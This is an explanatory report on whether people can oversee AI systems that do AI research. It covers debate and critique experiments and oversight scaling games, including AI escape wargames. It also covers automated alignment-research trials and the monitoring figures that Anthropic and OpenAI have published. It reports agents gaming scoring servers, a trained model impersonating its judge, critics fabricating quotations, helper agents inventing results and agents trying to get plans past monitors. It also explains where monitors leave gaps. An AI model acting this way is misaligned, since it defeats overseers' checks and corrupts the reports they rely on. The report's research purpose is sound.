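The mixed results may depend on how good the critic is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model proposes a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and another copy says whether it agrees. A weaker model, the judge, sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the logic problems and the judge solved 12.5% when each worked alone.

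Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairings. Under the main instructions, the judge's score rose by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique could replace the whole debate at lower cost.

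In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had the critic's opinion, and summarised it instead. Extra reviews can therefore replace checking when a company adds AI reviewers. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but before relying on a critic, a developer could test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge still checks the solutions.

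### People who start with the wrong belief

Most of these judges were AI models standing in for people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges, who assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles behind the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger experiment that recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates.

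| What the judges saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, individual decisions | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The three improvements after debate are statistically significant. But the debate group started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean. A score of 58% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Khan's judges scored far higher, but they knew which quotations were genuine.

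People's reported confidence helps to identify their more accurate judgements. When Carro and colleagues kept only the 28% of judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75%.

AI judges knew more about the topics to begin with, but debate didn't reliably help them. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. A company that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI ones couldn't assume the human results would carry over.

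Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority accepted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, correct minorities gave in 11.1% of the time and wrong minorities accepted the right answer 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. This supports using reviewers that don't share the same weaknesses.

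### When training teaches a model to fool its judge

In the experiments on critiques and debate so far, nobody has used the judge's verdicts to train the system under review. A developer would want to do that, but it might lead to reward hacking.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates the problem using very small models and school mathematics. One model learned from the verdicts of a judge six times its size. The judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Another judge ended up accepting almost every answer when only 2% were correct. Even the strongest judge in the main tests accepted a neat solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

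Better judges were fooled less badly. Wang wanted to know whether this depended on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model, but twelve combinations of models were too few to tell. If it depends on the judge's own ability, a good enough judge could stay useful for overseeing automated research as AI improves. If it depends on the gap, judges have to improve as fast as the models they judge.

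Debate can slow this kind of cheating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

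Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising.

Next, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to play a critic as well, with a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

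(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early trials of the method, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. These limits also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and bluffed. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. A similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in 2026 had a less favourable result. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

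In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for recognising whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. This matters for research that people can't follow, because it shows that an AI system can detect that a result is wrong and still fail to convince its supervisor.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

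In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They treat oversight as a game between two AI models, a Guard that tries to detect or stop bad behaviour and a Houdini that tries to get away with it. None of the models they used is newer than early 2025.

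Each model plays both roles against the others, and its results give it a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If *E*<sub>G</sub> is the Guard's rating and *E*<sub>H</sub> the Houdini's, then:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

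Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with general Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They model the relation as a sloping line with flat ends. The line is flat at the low end because models below a certain ability can't play the game at all, and flat at the high end because extra ability no longer helps, as with a perfect player of noughts and crosses. The slopes show whether greater ability helps the overseer or the system it oversees.

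| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through discussion and votes | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | The judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that someone hid in a program | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
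| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | The Guard, hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap between judge and model widens. The 51.7% success rate in Debate is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picks at random wins half of all debates, though it makes Debate look much safer than the other games. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

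The percentages in the last column are projections. The weakest and strongest models on the study's list were only 274 points apart, so estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The projections also assume that each generation of AI checks the next, as in the earlier ten-generation example, with the best possible number of steps.

A chain makes each step easier but adds more steps that can fail. In the simplest version, both roles gain equally from general ability. Let *D* be the total gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the Guard's advantage in rating points against an opponent of the same general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is:

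[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*)

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the Guard's advantage is 400. A single overseer succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two 25%, a chain of four 33% and a chain of eight 27%, so even the best choice, four, usually fails. If the Guard has no advantage, a single overseer succeeds only 1% of the time, and adding more lowers that rate. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if checking is easier than deceiving at equal ability.

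Engels and colleagues also calculate how long control would last if developers had to repeat the process. If each new generation carried a 10% risk of permanent failure, the chance that developers were still in control would fall below half after seven generations. That would take three and a half years with a new generation every six months, or seven months with one every month. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows why faster research is dangerous even if the risk per generation stays the same.

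Like the ten-generation example, the study treats the steps in a chain as independent. Its Houdinis were also ordinary models told to deceive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently.

### From short questions to research

These results apply best to parts of research that resemble the test questions, such as finding bugs, misquoted sources and arithmetic mistakes. An AI critic could save reviewers much of the time they now spend looking for such errors, provided they check its findings.

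Other parts of research are fuzzy tasks, where experts may reasonably disagree. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate training carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. They expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in such tasks. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether the method had worked, since every experiment described here depends on someone knowing the right answers.

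The volume of decisions is a separate difficulty. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person read up to 600 words of debate to choose between two answers to a question. At that rate, a reviewer facing 1,000 disputed decisions would have to read up to 600,000 words. The experiments mostly measure accuracy per decision, not how many decisions a person can handle in a day. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on extending human oversight to the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce, and no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production.

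## Experiments in which AI systems do alignment research

The experiments on debate and critiques tested how well a judge can check an AI system's answer to a single question. In three studies from 2026, researchers instead gave AI agents whole research projects. Two of the studies, both from Anthropic, used problems that a computer could score. The third, from a group at Princeton University and its collaborators, used open-ended questions that only experts could judge.

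### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a future system that surpasses them.

The student was a small open model, about eight times the size of the teacher. In the main task, the student learned from the teacher's partly wrong labels and then judged which of two chat replies was better. As in the earlier weak-to-strong experiments, the aim was to close the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student reaches after training on correct labels. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a student that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

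Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, running for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison favours the agents, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only 112 hours, and because the agents could also invent new methods.

People chose the problem, models, data and scoring method. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity. The agents then formed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Without the starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had. A fixed workflow also reduced their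 progress.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction. This description omits the work of catching agents that cheated.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents didn't have the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. Even so, they found several ways to score well without solving the problem.

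On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to tell which AI model had written each program and how often that model was right. Some agents recovered hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

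The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the trial, reports that the company's researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. They also used maths and coding only to test finished methods, not in the main search. Disqualification removes only the cheating that someone notices, and Anthropic concluded that people will have to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

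Part of the 97% may also come from luck or from a close fit to one dataset. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could try many versions of a method and keep the one that scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were therefore using the test data to choose methods.

### Why the result didn't transfer cleanly

Tests on other data better measure what the agents achieved. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made the student worse at coding.

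The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the original report, it had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task, so the method behind the 97% figure was apparently never tested this way.

The method that failed works as follows:

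1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two replies it prefers, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Use these preferences to estimate when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong.
3. Combine the two sources into a probability that each label is correct.
4. Train the student on those probabilities, then repeat the estimate using the student's improved predictions.

On Anthropic's data, the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the teacher. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test on a large model before relying on such a method, which would take far more computing power than the original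 experiment.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could train other models to behave better. Anthropic announced the work in August under a bolder title, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour:

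| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
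| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents first surveyed the research on a failure. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results as they went. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't simply train the model to imitate a stronger one.

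For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, if a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method scores zero overall if it fails to improve any one of the benchmarks. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

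Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that uses AI to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

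This is better evidence of transfer than the April trial produced. The April report recommended letting agents work with several datasets, and the August results support that advice, because the methods didn't generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark. But all the benchmarks measure failures that researchers already know about, so agents would have no benchmark to optimise for if a new kind of failure appeared.

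### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

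Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The researchers implemented each human proposal as written and scored it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The scoring was strict, so a promising idea could get zero because of one weakness that its author might have fixed after seeing the result.

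The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 percentage points, the best of 150 would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four human ideas would look about 3 points better. The human participants may not have been the strongest people in the field, and researchers at leading companies might have more time and stronger reasons to work on their ideas.

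Chen and colleagues instead suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and refine the promising ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. People would still have to decide whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

In another test, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. Different starting points had helped the agents in April, so this result suggests that people's role in choosing a direction may be shrinking for problems of this kind. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same human research.

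### Training a stronger successor

Most of these experiments used a strong agent to improve a much weaker model. Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This setup is closer to a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

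Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

That is a promising result for so little data. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same audit that measured its success. The test also covered a gap of only two points, so it provides little evidence about models far stronger than their overseers. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements in their study would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

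The short experiments may also make alignment research look faster than it will be. Some failures might appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt to fix them could take days too. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a different test, without a score, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked agents to answer research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

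One question was whether developers can separate an AI model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. This is close to alignment research because such traits affect whether a model cheats or takes unauthorised actions. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

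The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts, but didn't help with the research itself.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detection paper scored 1.

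In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a good reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait. The reviewer David Africa pointed out that such a measure can be circular, because the model may have learned the vocabulary and little else. When the agent made a fair comparison, its method was no better than an existing one.

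In the detection paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then proposed a simpler detector that closely resembled earlier work. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

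Both agents started with ideas that the reviewers found reasonable, then gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later found, so AI reviews might help people find faults in research. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate. The agents responded to the comments by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

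Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents reported negative results and gave up claims they couldn't support. Helper agents misrepresented or invented results five times, but the main agents caught this before the final drafts. The papers' failures came from poor research judgement, although the agents documented the papers' limitations well.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. The paper discloses that its core team includes people who doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. Two members of that team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote "AI as Normal Technology". A second run of the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The team couldn't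 test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), whose experiments concerned the creation of new benchmarks, also reports that people still played a pivotal part in forming ideas. This fits the difference between the August study and the two rejected papers: agents need less guidance when someone has already decided how to measure success.

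### Who checked the work

The three main studies used very different kinds of checking:

| Study | Who or what checked | Human effort | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A scoring server, then the authors | Far less than inventing the methods would have taken, by the authors' account | Yes, hidden correct labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmarks, an audit tool and AI monitors | AI did most of the checking, because people couldn't rerun so many methods | Partly, since benchmarks only stand in for good behaviour |
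| Kirgis and colleagues | The papers' original authors | Days of review, plus more than 100 hours studying the agents' logs | No, only expert judgement |

The April trial supports the argument that research is easier to check than to do, though Wen and colleagues did not report the hours involved. They could still understand every method the agents proposed. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

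In the August study, agents had to write a short paper describing each method before they saw its results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data and other shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. After each run, AI monitors searched the full record, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

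The true number could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so agents and monitors may have had the same blind spots. If the monitors caught half of the cheating, there were 78 cases. Some agents wrote openly about trying to get a plan past the monitor, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that the agents it tested were poor at locating hacks, which is another reason for caution.

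The effort of checking is easier to estimate for the two rejected papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay on the study, reports that people spent over a hundred hours on the logs. If all of that time went on the two main runs, which lasted six days each, people spent about 21 minutes for every hour that an agent ran. The human time needed to check one unit of agent time, *c*, would then be about 0.35. If agents do 3.1 workdays of work per human workday, as OpenAI reports, and people spend 30% of their time on checking, they could check 28% of the work.

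This is a high estimate for ordinary review, because the team was trying to explain why the agents had failed. Deciding to reject the papers took less time, but it still took experts days. Ordinary peer review would have been quicker but less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The experts found serious faults in papers that were visibly weak and hard to read. Better agents could produce more convincing papers whose faults take longer to find. Bowkis and colleagues worry about such faults even when agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Studies have also found that reviewers can miss deliberate flaws in AI research work.

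The original authors had also spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and which earlier papers mattered. Nguyen, for example, could confirm from his own experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work. Most reviewers of automated research won't have this advantage. If agents take on questions that nobody has studied, a company would have to give reviewers time to learn the subject or rely on people who know much less about it.

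## Measurements inside AI companies

The experts who rejected the two AI-written papers had days to study each one. Companies that use agents for everyday research have far more work to check. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how they do that research. The figures show AI's share of the work growing quickly, but include much less about how well people check it.

### Code and code review

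By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who spend their days directing agents probably don't type more code than before, so Claude's true share may be above 80%. Anthropic says that its method misses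 some of Claude's code and that other programs generated part of the rest.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how eight times as much code affects research output. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that the code is no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. He notes that Claude, but no human reviewer, checked his mathematics.

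If everyone's output has grown eightfold since 2024, an engineer who spent 10% of the week reading colleagues' code then would now need 80% of the week at the same reading speed. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that people are still reading the code.

One project shows how much work a single person may now have to oversee. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Reviewing each fix for 15 minutes would have taken that engineer 25 working days, more than there were in the month. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but it wouldn't show whether they caused new problems elsewhere.

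Claude now reads every proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website and found that it would have caught about a third of them. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer doesn't simply share their blind spots. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it would have raised. Engineers also wrote the code in that test, so the result doesn't show how well Claude would catch its own mistakes.

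### Choosing the next step

Claude is already far better than people at some research tasks with a fixed goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs get 52 times faster.

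Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went off course for a while. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

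Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time on 129 such moments. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, chance could move that result by about eight percentage points either way.

The researchers were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had picked moments when their choices turned out badly. As a check, it ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

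Together, the two results give a rough idea of how the models compare with people. If *w* is the share of moments when the researcher chooses badly, a model with these success rates would have the better idea this often:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This is above one half only if *w* is more than about 68%. Anthropic doesn't say how common bad choices are, but skilled researchers presumably don't make them in two-thirds of their decisions. The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have overtaken people. It also compares a choice somebody carried out with one nobody tried, and the judge may favor ideas like its own.

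A model with these results could still be useful as a second opinion. It would help researchers avoid some detours if they could tell whether its idea was better than their own, but researchers who always followed its suggestions would often replace a good idea with a worse one.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The August results were:

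| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and less than at AL3 on the levels between | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution, with no person involved | None |

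In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models as raters. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The ratings can also miss anything people didn't write down. For example, if an engineer talked a colleague out of an agent's plan in person, the project could look more AI-led than it was.

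Two readings are too few to show where the index is heading. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. But any projection depends heavily on the assumed curve. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months. If it continued in a straight line, it would reach 51% in February 2027. If it followed the S-shaped logistic curve common in the spread of new technologies, it would reach 92% by then.

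Anthropic published figures on monitoring along with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent did only eight hours of work a day, and a person needed 0.2 days to check each day of agent work, checking all of it would take 6,000 people working full time.

Anthropic relies mostly on automated monitors instead. One examines every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor examines the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

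Business Today reports that the second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people see at most about one in a million of them this way. Engineers also see agents' work when they supervise it or review code. But people can examine these 50 cases closely only because AI has sorted through everything else, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many serious cases the monitors miss. The monitors are also meant to stop dangerous behaviour, so a badly designed experiment that does no immediate harm could pass through both.

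Anthropic also measured safety's share of its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. If that week was typical, Anthropic is automating safety research as well as capabilities research. Anthropic cautions that these shares don't show how much effort it spends on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much computing power.

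### Agents at OpenAI

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. If one agent waits an hour while three helpers search for a bug, the total could rise by four hours even though the researcher gets one answer.

Some OpenAI staff also use agents far more than others. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at its public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. The heaviest users may therefore have many times more work to check than the average suggests, and the median researcher may have less.

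OpenAI also used an AI classifier to read researchers' requests, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths, but people stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The measurements cover only tasks with a known outcome, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. This makes the success rates more reliable, but it excludes the work that is hardest to judge, which is largely what the argument about lost oversight concerns. For example, if an agent gives a researcher a plausible explanation for a model's strange behavior, there may be no clear outcome to record.

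Ramez Naam, who criticized METR's chart, reads OpenAI's data as evidence against fast acceleration because he sees success on the company's real research tasks as flat. This is a fair challenge to anyone who extrapolates from benchmarks, because if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, success on tasks of a fixed length should rise noticeably between January and July.

OpenAI describes a general rise where Naam sees little change. Both readings are uncertain because researchers are giving agents more complex work, and a four-hour task in July may be harder than one in January. Agents could therefore improve while their success rate stayed level. Research could also speed up at the same success rate if researchers gave agents more tasks. Naam's reading is therefore stronger evidence against rapid gains in what agents can do on real work than against faster research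 overall.

OpenAI sorted the text that its agents wrote by type of research activity and found that only a tiny part was high-level planning. That share probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next one may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

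Researchers are also asking each other for help less often. Posts have declined in one of their main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its sessions for helping people with experiments. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, but it may also weaken oversight, because people who help colleagues with broken experiments learn what those colleagues are doing.

### A survey of 16 people

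Companies also use internal evidence to decide whether their models are dangerous. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how much that survey could show.

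The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which people would have had to choose whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, so the risk could still have been substantial even if everyone had chosen it.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) explains in a summary of its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR dropped this complaint from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

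METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could still bias the result, because Anthropic followed up on answers that implied a higher risk. Someone who had misread the question and chosen the lowest answer would not have had the same chance to change it.

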